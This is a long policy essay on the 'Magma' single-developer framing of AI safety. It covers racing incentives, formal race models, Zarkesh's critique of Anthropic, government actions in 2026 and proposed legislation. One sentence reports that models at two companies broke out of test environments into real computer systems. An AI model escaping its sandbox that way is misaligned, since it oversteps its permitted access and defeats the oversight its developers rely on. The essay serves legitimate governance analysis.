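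Anthropic says it weakened its promise to pause because its rivals would not make similar ones. If that was the reason, it should strengthen the promise when they do. By late 2026, the heads of several rival companies had publicly backed slower progress, and OpenAI had paused some of its training. Anthropic could state now what its competitors would have to do, and what evidence it would accept, before it restored an unconditional promise. Outsiders could then check whether Anthropic restored the promise once those conditions were met.

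## Whether the framing licenses racing

Because a company can nearly always name a worse competitor, critics accuse the single-developer framing of licensing racing. The charge can mean three different things:

- The framing recommends racing, so that anyone who followed Karnofsky's advice would race.
- Companies use the framing to justify racing, whatever their real reasons are.
- Belief in the framing causes racing, so that the industry moves faster than it would if nobody held that belief.

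Karnofsky's writing shows whether he recommended racing, and companies' statements show how they justify their speed. It is much harder to establish that the framing caused racing, because that requires comparing the real industry with a hypothetical one without the framing.

### What Karnofsky recommended

In 2021, the year before he wrote about Magma, Karnofsky described two ways of thinking about powerful AI in *How to make the best of the most important century?*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. In the "caution" frame, the main danger is that somebody develops the technology in a rush, and the remedy is to slow down and cooperate. In the "competition" frame, the main concern is which country or company develops it first, and the right response may be to speed up the one you trust.

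Karnofsky took both frames seriously and was unsure which mattered more, but he feared that people would overrate competition. He thought that people find helping good guys beat bad guys more exciting than avoiding a disaster for everyone, and that they are too confident about who the good guys are. Speeding up a favoured company is also lucrative. Critics of Magma now make much the same complaint.

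He later compared the deployment problem to racing through a minefield where one mine could endanger all the racers. A careful developer has to move fast enough that nobody else's AI can overpower it, but slowly enough not to cause a disaster itself. He hoped that developers would accept a lower chance of winning if it made a good outcome more likely for everyone, and suggested that rivals who both preferred to go slowly might make a deal or even merge.

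Karnofsky therefore did not recommend racing, if racing means cutting safety work to get ahead. But Magma has to keep improving its AI to stay ahead, and he gave no rule for how much speed that justifies. A reader of another of his essays worried that every AI company would see itself as the careful one and take this as a reason to carry on, and Karnofsky agreed that this was a concern.

### How companies justify their speed

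AI companies argue this way in public. In 2023 Anthropic held that leading on safety required building advanced models, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. In February 2026, when the company dropped its implied promise to pause, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said unilateral commitments had not seemed to make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* quotes him and asks why the company should stop even pretending to lead by example.

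In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that slowing recursive self-improvement would be good, but could leave everyone less safe if it let "the least cautious actors catch up technologically". Olson, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, calls the company's reasoning circular and unfalsifiable. She asks why a runaway improvement in AI would be safer if it started at Anthropic. That is a good question, but the reasoning isn't circular, because it rests on claims about the world that could turn out to be wrong.

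### The argument for staying ahead

The argument has four premises:

1. If we hold back, someone else will build dangerous AI anyway.
2. We are safer than whoever would lead in our place.
3. A lead lets us do safety work that we could not otherwise do.
4. Our own efforts speed up other developers only a little.

If all four are true, a company that wants to lower the risk should try to stay ahead.

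The best-known challenge to the claim that someone will build advanced AI anyway is Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), which lists valuable technologies that people have delayed or avoided out of caution. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Countries with little else in common have refrained from cloning people. Progress can be slow even when nobody objects to it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

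These examples apply less well to AI in 2026, when several companies are close to the frontier and earn billions from it. Grace's point about finite delays is more useful. She suspects that people who can't stop a technology for ever treat any shorter delay as worthless. Even if someone else would eventually build it, they might not build it as soon, and a company that stays ahead by bringing the danger forward by three years leaves everyone three fewer years for safety research. The rival may also be less determined than the argument assumes. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence.

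Whether "we are safer" is true depends on who would lead instead. In late 2026, the most likely alternative to Anthropic is OpenAI, whose chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called racing towards recursive self-improvement risky. Fortune reported that he favours both voluntary slowing and binding rules. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, thought that both cared more about beating each other than about safety, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). That summer, the two companies disclosed about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems. Amodei describes Anthropic's incidents as less severe, and Anthropic has the better record on written policies and outside evaluators. Anthropic may well be safer, then, but by a smaller margin than a phrase like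 "the least cautious actors" suggests.

The claim that a lead gives a developer time for safety work has a good defence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks that an extra year or two now, before models become critically capable, could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, extra time is most useful shortly before that point, which is when a leader would have it.

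The leader still has to stop and use its lead for safety work. Recent leads have typically lasted about seven weeks, far less than the year or two Amodei has in mind. Grace adds that winning is futile if the careful team still can't make its AI safe in the time available.

The claim that a company speeds up others only a little is the hardest to check. Anthropic held back its first chatbot in 2022, but OpenAI set off a race anyway. One more strong competitor could still make that race faster. Better products raise what customers expect, large revenues draw in investors, and rivals can train their own models on a better model's outputs (distillation).

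### A model of a race

Much of the formal work on AI races goes back to a short model by three researchers at Oxford. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI:

- Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*.
- Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
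- The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions cost speed.
- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e*, called enmity, runs from 0 (the team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Winning depends mostly on skill when *µ* is large and mostly on skimping on safety when it is small.

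Armstrong and his colleagues looked for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In the first case they considered, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Each extra win is worth *s* × *e*, the difference between its own success and a rival's. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added *ε* to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that value is more than 1, the equilibrium is total safety. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety.

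If all teams know each other's capability, the most capable team wins. If it leads the runner-up by *Δ*, it can maintain a safety level of at most *Δ*/*e*, because if it were any more careful, the runner-up would find it worthwhile to cut corners and overtake it. If teams know only their own capability, the weaker ones take more risks.

The formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 1:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
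|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Adding three teams raises the risk in every case in the table. More teams can lower the risk, though, when skill matters greatly and teams know only their own capability, because a weak, reckless team is then less likely to win. The risk is always lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor anyone else's, which surprised Armstrong and his colleagues. Once teams know their own capability, sharing that information can help if enmity is low and skill matters little.

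This model gives some support to defenders of staying ahead. With an enmity of 1, a leader 0.3 ahead can maintain only 30% safety, and doubling the lead allows 60%. But the leader is limited by the runner-up's enmity, and halving that has the same effect as doubling the lead, because a rival that minds the leader's success less has less reason to cut corners on safety.

The model can't show whether the world is better off with a careful company in the race, because all its teams are equally averse to a disaster and differ only in skill. In the model, a team also can't make another more capable by competing with it.

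Later work questions other assumptions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the model and points out that the model treats a disaster as equally bad for every firm. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a racer can't assume the other side's speed is fixed. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested a race on human participants and found that falling behind led to less safe development. If real companies behave the same way, a careful leader that pulls further ahead may make the companies behind it less careful. That would be a problem for the Magma plan, although people playing a simplified game have much less to lose than a company does.

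### Grace's case for slowing down

Grace thinks people call AI development an arms race too readily. She compares three two-player games. In her arms race, a player who builds weapons loses one unit, and a player who builds alone takes ten units from the other. In what she calls the suicide race, if anyone builds, both players lose ten units, and each builder loses one more. In the third game, building has a 50% chance of destroying everything, and otherwise the arms race goes ahead as usual.

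| Your payoff | Arms race | Suicide race | 50% chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only you build | +9 | −11 | −1 |
| Only the other player builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −11 | −6 |

In the arms race, you should build regardless of what the other player does, and in the suicide race you should never build. In the third game you should copy the other player, so both can safely hold back if each expects the other to. With Grace's payoffs, the arms race becomes the copying game once the chance of destruction passes 45%, and the suicide race once it passes 90%. She stresses that she made the numbers up. Extinction, for example, is far worse than the loss she assumes, which is ten times the cost of building AI. A larger loss would lower the first threshold but leave the second at 90%, because once the other player builds, you are equally likely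 to suffer that loss whether or not you build.

These games assume that both players agree about the danger, but real developers don't. Suppose one player puts the chance of destruction at 5% and the other at 60%. The optimist will build regardless. The pessimist would prefer that neither build, but now expects to lose 7 units by building and 10 by holding back, and so builds too. This is close to Magma's situation, and it shows why a cautious company might join a race it thinks nobody should run. It is also a reason to try to change the optimist's mind.

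In Grace's more elaborate model, each player divides its effort between safety and capability, and some of one player's safety work can help the other. In one example, unaligned AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, and your opponent spends nothing on safety and might use a victory badly. If you spend everything on safety, your chance of winning drops from 50% to zero, but half of your safety work carries over to your opponent. In the model, this is still your best choice, because giving the likely winner half the maximum level of safety is worth more than a 50% chance of winning unsafely.

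In Armstrong's model, by contrast, a losing team's safety work is worthless. Grace concedes that her own models probably aren't very good and that small changes in the numbers can reverse the advice. The advice depends heavily on whether a rival would use the research it received.

She had no strong view on any particular measure, but thought the first guess about slowing some AI research should be "probably". She complained that people who worried about AI put enormous effort into the enormously difficult task of aligning it, but little into the difficult task of slowing it down. She wrote that coordination needn't involve a world government. Her example was that everyone on Earth coordinates to eat very little sand because nobody wants to eat it, and she argued that AI would be similar if enough people believed it would probably kill them.

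In an article for TIME, she compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. One person in the crowd reasons that sprinting might break the ice, but that Bob might sprint too, and less carefully. Karnofsky's minefield analogy is similar. The two writers disagree about how hard a careful developer should try to stay ahead.

### An invented break-even example

The argument for staying ahead can fail even if the company is much safer than its rivals. In this example, the chance of catastrophe is 20% if no careful company enters the race. If one does enter, it has a 40% chance of winning, with an 8% risk of catastrophe if it wins. Its rivals win the other 60% of the time.

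| Rivals' risk after the company enters | Calculation | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 40% × 8 + 60% × 15 | 12.2% |
| 20% | 40% × 8 + 60% × 20 | 15.2% |
| 26% | 40% × 8 + 60% × 26 | 18.8% |
| 28% | 40% × 8 + 60% × 28 | 20.0% |
| 30% | 40% × 8 + 60% × 30 | 21.2% |

If the rivals carry on as before, the careful company cuts the total risk by almost five percentage points. If the extra competition hurries them and raises their risk to 26%, most of that benefit disappears. If their risk rises above 28%, the careful company has made the world more dangerous, even though the company itself is less than a third as risky as its rivals.

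A company that is less likely to win has less room for error. With a 20% chance of winning instead of 40%, it would break even when its rivals' risk reached 23% rather than 28%. Underestimating its own risk would shrink the margin further. At the original 40% chance of winning, an actual risk of 14% instead of 8% would lower the threshold from 28% to 24%.

The effect also depends on which rival the company displaces. Suppose the 20% was the average for two equally strong rivals, one with a risk of 10% and the other 30%, and that neither changes its behaviour. If the new company takes all of its chances from the more dangerous rival, the total risk falls to 11.2%. If it takes them all from the safer one, perhaps by hiring away its most careful staff, the total falls only to 19.2%.

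### Zarkesh's letter

Shaya Zarkesh makes the causal charge most fully in an open letter, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026). He joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team, and resigned about three months before publishing the letter. He says he left partly because he no longer felt confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off.

He has no doubt that the company's founders were sincere, and thinks Amodei cares immensely about the world. His argument begins from that sincerity. People who believe Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good have "a strong altruistic case for keeping Anthropic ahead". They can more easily justify compromises on safety that keep the company at the frontier, and they hold anything that might let it fall behind to a very high standard.

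The case for staying ahead depends on the rivals being worse. Zarkesh therefore thinks Anthropic has an incentive to keep a low opinion of them, especially of OpenAI and Sam Altman, because a kinder view would make its own speed harder to defend. Individual employees have a similar incentive. Someone who has built an identity around altruism will find it very uncomfortable to consider that their work does harm, and thinking better of a competitor makes that possibility harder to dismiss. He admits he didn't see the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he had left.

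He describes a gradual change in Anthropic's strategy. At first the company wasn't sure it should do research on making AI more capable at all. Then it aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually it came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. His examples of safety policies that gave way to competition include the promise to pause, which Anthropic ended.

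Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has sped up the race by advancing the frontier itself, by helping Chinese developers through distillation, and by pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on self-improving AI. He is more worried that the company's hawkish attitude to its competitors and China has obstructed cooperation. Companies can't agree to slow down without some trust, because any agreement will leave room for judgment.

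Zarkesh's example of a gesture that deserved trust is from November 2026, when OpenAI published figures showing how well its base models predict text. Such figures are among an AI company's most closely guarded secrets, and OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. Zarkesh calls this an olive branch, but grants that the measure is a rough guide to danger and that OpenAI may expect to benefit from a speed limit based on it. According to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026), he thought Amodei had brushed the disclosure aside. He wrote that it is hard to lead people by example after alienating them. He now considers his earlier view of Altman "far too cynical".

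Zarkesh's letter credits Anthropic for its safety research, its work on regulation, its embedded evaluators and its postponed training run, and doesn't call for the company to close. He believes it could now do a great deal of good. IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* reports that he wants Amodei and Altman to spend more time talking to each other. He also urges his former colleagues to meet more people from elsewhere in the industry. Anthropic declined to comment, according to *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Says the Lab's 'Only We Can Do AI Safely' Stance* (Faisal, 2026).

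In the terms of Armstrong's model, Zarkesh is saying that a company's belief in its own goodness can raise enmity. This is a plausible account of how well-meaning people could end up racing, and he saw enough of Anthropic from the inside that his description of its reasoning deserves weight.

However, a motive for believing something is not evidence that the belief is false. Anthropic could have strong incentives to distrust OpenAI and still be right to do so, and Zarkesh accepts that the distrust has a history. He changed his mind after hundreds of conversations, many with employees of other AI companies, who have an interest in seeming trustworthy. He is also better placed to know how his colleagues justified their decisions than what OpenAI and Google would have done without them.

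### Amodei's race to the top

Amodei gave a different account of Anthropic's influence at about the same time, in the second of his essays on pacing. He writes that the company's "Race to the Top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and making them profitable, so that rivals adopt them. It does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Other companies can use the safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and they may copy its practices to attract the same recruits and customers. Its published risk analyses also help the public oversee the whole industry. He says Anthropic was founded because it could, in this way, make the overall risk from AI lower than if the company didn't exist.

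In the break-even example, Zarkesh expects a careful company to raise its rivals' risk above 20%, while Amodei expects it to lower that risk. Both effects could happen at once. If competition added 10 percentage points and good examples removed 4, the rivals' risk would be 26%, and the company would still do slightly more good than harm.

Amodei admits a "real tension" in the strategy. He writes that a leading company can pull others upwards more forcefully, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". In a footnote he adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead.

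The footnote weakens the case for being first. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to the top, and that it draws other companies into both. If the company could improve its rivals' habits from second place, it would have to show that the extra influence of being first is worth the extra speed. Not everyone at Anthropic seems to agree with the footnote. In a list that Mowshowitz discusses in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's work on legislation, attributes the comment "you can't do safety from second place" to the company.

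### What either side knows about causes

Amodei's best evidence is that other companies have followed Anthropic's example. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks after Anthropic published its own in 2023, and OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators soon after Anthropic did. The order of events fits his account, but the companies may have been reacting to the same accidents and political pressure. The White House accord of September 2026 advocated similar steps for the whole industry. His story about recruits comes from someone with a stake in the answer, and he gives no figures for how often a rival changed its practices.

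Weaker rules may have spread in the same way. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each had a clause about careless rivals within about six months of Anthropic's broader exception. They could have copied Anthropic, or all three companies could have noticed the same problem.

Replying to Calvin, Amodei listed other sacrifices Anthropic had made, including aggressive filters against biological misuse and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. These show that the company will accept losses, but they are little evidence of whether its rivals became any safer.

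Zarkesh's evidence has the opposite gap. He can report how people at Anthropic justified speed, and the company's own statements support his account, but that justification may not be why the company moved fast. A company growing as fast as Anthropic would have had strong commercial reasons to stay at the frontier, whatever its staff believed about their own altruism. Google and OpenAI have also raced, without quite the same justification.

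The belief probably had its largest effect in 2021, when Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought they could build AI more safely. Without that belief, there might have been one fewer company at the frontier. Karnofsky's Magma scenario can't have caused this, because he published it the following year. At most, it clarified an idea that its readers at AI companies already held.

Better evidence may exist inside the companies. If OpenAI or Google had moved up a training run because of an Anthropic release, their planning documents would probably record it. If Anthropic's managers had rejected a delay because they did not trust OpenAI to wait, its records might show that. METR's evaluators have broad enough access at Anthropic to ask about such decisions, but OpenAI's assessors probably do not, since their terms are narrower.

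## What the framing leaves out about governments

Governments, like rivals, can upset a company's plans. In June 2026 the American government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models and asked OpenAI to restrict its newest one. Karnofsky's scenario includes many tasks for governments, but it doesn't cover how Magma would prepare for this kind of intervention.

In the scenario, governments might create the monitoring agency IAIA, help enforce rules on AI and, as a last resort, suppress dangerous projects by force. Karnofsky assumes that existing governments continue much as before, and leaves improving them to the world as a whole.

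Governments have a role in the scenario, but Magma or IAIA generally works out what should happen, and governments supply the legal authority or the force. They appear as instruments, and the plan covers only how they could help. Treating them as actors would also require considering what they want and what they might do to the company.

The objection has three versions:

- Governments can override the company's decisions.
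- They have aims of their own, which may conflict with the company's.
- They have a claim to make some decisions that no company has a right to make.

Karnofsky anticipated part of the second version. He warned that a government might respond to alarming news about AI by hurrying to deploy the most advanced systems before its rivals. He also expected that some governments might later use AI to seize power. But he assumed they would defer to IAIA by default.

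### A monitor that is also a customer

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that told federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were covered, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. The order expressly did not authorize compulsory licensing.

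This sounds a little like the monitoring that IAIA would do, but the test concerns what a model can do to computer networks, not whether it has goals its makers never intended. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an apparent shift in federal policy away from problems such as aligning AI with human values and towards security. It also describes a memorandum Trump issued three days after the order, directing national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff.

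A plan written for Magma would have misjudged the recipients of Magma's warnings. Magma shares evidence of danger so that IAIA and governments will act to reduce it. If Magma reported that its new model could break into well-defended networks, an intelligence agency might agree that the model was dangerous and also want to use it.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On June 10, Amodei called for mandatory testing of advanced models and for government power to block dangerous ones, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. Two days later, the government blocked two of Anthropic's models.

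The US government used export controls, which restrict the technology that companies may supply to foreigners. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and required the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned off both models for every customer.

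The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply with the government's order. The order followed reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same software flaws, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. An unnamed White House official called the order "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

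Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on July 1. By then it had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organizations.

In Karnofsky's plan, Magma decides how long to wait, and the main risk of waiting is that a rival may catch up. In this case, the government made one company wait while its competitors kept selling. The wait lasted 19 days, more than a third of the seven weeks that a leading model has typically stayed on top.

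The order could also have damaged the plan from inside. Magma relies on its best AI to speed up alignment research, and a similar order would stop its foreign researchers from using that AI. Magma also wants its AI to find and patch security flaws before hostile systems exploit them. Much the same skill in Fable 5 alarmed officials, because an attacker can use it too.

Magma also could not have avoided the problem just by winning the government's trust, because different departments may treat the same company differently. In March the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a term it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. The Commerce Department, which issued the June order, already had an agreement to test Anthropic's models before release. Allison's warning against treating an organization as one person, which he first made about governments, applies to Magma's partners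 as well as to Magma.

### The customers of GPT-5.6

OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to the government for a month before releasing it on June 26. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company expected to stagger the release, but not to start with only about 20 partners or to need government approval for each customer. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI said it had agreed to the limits at the government's request and did not want them to become the long-term default. OpenAI released the model more widely in July.

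Karnofsky wanted Magma to share sensitive information selectively, favouring cautious developers. The government had the final say over who received GPT-5.6, and its concerns were about security. A government might reject a customer that Magma considered careful, perhaps because the customer was foreign.

But someone writing a plan for Magma would also have underestimated how governments can help. From June 26 to July 1, the newest models from both leading companies were under government restrictions. A company that waits alone may lose customers to its main rival, but it loses fewer if the rival waits too. A government can impose the same wait on both, so neither has to trust the other. These restrictions covered access to finished models and did not stop the companies from training better ones.

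The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the supposedly voluntary order had in effect made approval compulsory. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) noted in mid-October that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered. Magma would have had to plan around rules it might not have been able to read.

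### The refusal to slow down, and the accord

In September, Amodei called for slower AI development, and the heads of several rival companies backed him. Trump refused, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins," and dismissed the companies' fears as a hoax, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

Karnofsky wanted Magma to use alarming evidence to argue for slowing AI development everywhere. The leading companies had now jointly made that argument to a president whose stated aim was to stay ahead of China. Better evidence might have changed his view of the danger, but not necessarily that aim. His administration's decisions in June and September are also easier to reconcile if it mainly wanted to keep American AI strong and out of foreign hands than if it mainly feared misalignment.

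David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told the companies to slow down if their unreleased models scared them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He was partly right, since Anthropic later postponed a training run without asking anybody. But his answer is incomplete in the same way as a single-developer plan that ignores inaction risk, because one company's restraint doesn't stop the others.

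On September 29, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company would monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of the process. The signatories would also meet regularly to set standards.

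*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei called it "a start", and Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility. The accord's text allows that laws might follow, but makes each company responsible for the safety of its own technology.

The accord is closer to Karnofsky's scenario than anything else the American government did in 2026, because it relies on outside checks and shared standards. A plan for Magma would still have gone wrong if it counted on a body like IAIA to act against a dangerous project, because the accord is voluntary and its auditors report to the companies' own boards.

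### A second government with different rules

On August 2, 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce the European Union's rules on general-purpose AI models. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can demand documents, obtain access to models, require companies to reduce risks, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, wherever the developer is based, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

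Anthropic's revenue has recently run at $81 billion a year, and 3% of that is about $2.4 billion. California's maximum fine for violating a safety framework is $1 million.

Magma would need to change its policy of selective sharing. Developers must notify the European Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so Magma could not keep such a project secret until it judged the time was right.

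The leading developer might also face contradictory demands. Conner lists as an open question whether the American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, the Commission could demand access that Washington had forbidden. Karnofsky's plan has one international agency and no procedure for resolving disputes between the governments behind it.

The Commission may struggle to use its powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the planned staff and budget of the Commission's AI Office inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise these models. Magma could reasonably expect slow enforcement, but it would be unwise to assume there will be none.

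### Who may accept a risk for everyone

Even if every government had cooperated with the companies in 2026, the third version of the objection would still apply. Another Lawfare article quotes Anthropic describing its decision to build a technology it considers dangerous as "a calculated bet on our part". If the bet goes badly, the people harmed will include billions who had no say in it.

The argument from legitimacy is that a decision to expose everyone to a serious danger needs some authority from the people exposed, and that a company doesn't have it. Shareholders can authorize directors to risk the shareholders' money, but not other people's lives.

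One reply is that people impose risks on strangers all the time. Drivers, for example, don't ask pedestrians for permission. But drivers need licences and have to obey speed limits, and the governments that make those rules answer to pedestrians as well as drivers.

A better reply is that Magma exposes people to danger whatever it does, because a less careful company may cause a catastrophe if Magma holds back. That is true, but it doesn't mean Magma should be the one to choose between the dangers. A doctor whose patient faces a risk with or without surgery still asks the patient. In an emergency she may operate on an unconscious patient without asking, because there is no time. Magma has 6 to 24 months, which is enough time to ask. A company would have a stronger case for calling its situation an emergency if a rival were a few weeks behind and its government wouldn't answer.

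Philosophers disagree about whether good results can make up for a lack of authority. Some think good performance is what justifies authority, so Magma should decide if it really would decide best. Others think people are entitled to a say even when somebody else would choose better.

The appeal to results is also hard to apply in practice, because nobody knows the results when Magma has to decide. Suppose Magma deploys its system because it estimates a 6% chance of catastrophe if it deploys and a 9% chance if it waits, due to a careless rival. If the first estimate was right but the true risk of waiting was only 4%, Magma made the wrong choice. There was still a 94% chance that no catastrophe would follow, so a good outcome would be weak evidence that it had chosen well.

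Saunders makes a related point about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. People had plausible arguments that joining it would prevent a greater horror. He prefers principles that limit the damage if the person following them is wrong.

Accurate risk estimates wouldn't determine whether the risk is worth taking, either. Someone with a fatal illness might accept a 6% risk of catastrophe for the chance of a cure, while the parents of healthy children might refuse. Magma's engineers aren't entitled to make that choice for everyone just because they know more about AI.

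Governments have only a partial claim to decide. Only American voters can remove their president, but a catastrophe would also harm people in other countries. A government can also use its authority arbitrarily. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* criticizes the June order for relying on non-public reports and decisions made in private. When Anthropic complied, it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent and fair process set out in law.

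### Acting before there is a law

Defenders of the single-developer framing can answer that governments may act late or badly. Karnofsky has written that he was nervous about most ways governments might get involved in AI at the time, partly because governments find it harder than companies do to drop rules that no longer make sense. The James Madison Institute warns that a government vetting models before release could extract concessions from their developers.

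These are good reasons to limit what governments can do. The Atlantic Council article, for instance, recommends public criteria for restricting a model and a written finding of broad, ongoing harm, sent to congressional committees within 48 hours. Emergency orders would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed them with new evidence. But the risk of bad government action is no reason to leave governments out of Magma's plan, since an erratic government can disrupt it more than a predictable one.

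A company like Magma must also make choices while it waits for better laws or for a legitimate authority to take over, because stopping work is itself a choice. It can prefer steps it could later reverse, and say in advance which decisions it would hand over and to whom.

A leading developer can also ask for legislation, as Amodei did in November 2026 when he proposed five principles for American law. The details below come from Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* and Ekonomist's *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*.

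- **Risk assessment:** Developers would assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it.
- **Testing and auditing:** Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- **Embedded evaluators:** Every leading developer would give outside assessors nearly the access that employees have.
- **Speed limits:** Developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, and an authority could extend the wait.
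- **Pacing:** Developers would have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable.

According to InfoCom, Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait by itself. That is less than a quarter of the shortest period Amodei suggests for the law. The difference illustrates why a company might want legislation, which would make its rivals wait too.

The proposal was much stricter than a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated privately. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* described the draft after Politico obtained it in October.

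| | Draft bill | Amodei's principles |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for blocking a model | Imminent danger of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people | Failed safety tests, or capabilities that outpace safeguards |
| Who could block it | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | The government |
| State laws | Overrides some state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | States may adopt stricter rules |

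After the June order, a company could understandably want a judge involved. Anthropic defended the draft as sensible policies it had advocated since June, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. But a threshold of imminent catastrophe would leave the government little power to act on early warnings, and the risks that worry Karnofsky may give no clear warning.

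Others think even the November principles are too weak. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI objected that they would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that nobody can reliably judge how dangerous a future model will be, so official approval might only make risky development look safe. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI permanently and pause advanced development until federal rules exist, so a company that asks for regulation can't be sure lawmakers will pass what it proposed.

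Charlie Bullock of the research organization LawAI liked Amodei's essay but thought Anthropic's lobbying showed that it wanted as little democratic oversight as possible. He proposed testing this by writing the strong federal bill the essay describes and then having Anthropic say publicly whether it supports the bill.

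## Agreements between companies and between countries

A strong federal law could make every American developer wait, but it would not bind developers in China, and Congress has not passed one. Developers and governments can also agree to slow down together. In Karnofsky's scenario, the leading developer, Magma, looks for deals with its competitors but gets its time for safety work mainly from its lead. Critics object that this makes the time available for safety work depend on one company staying ahead, when several companies could create that time by working together.

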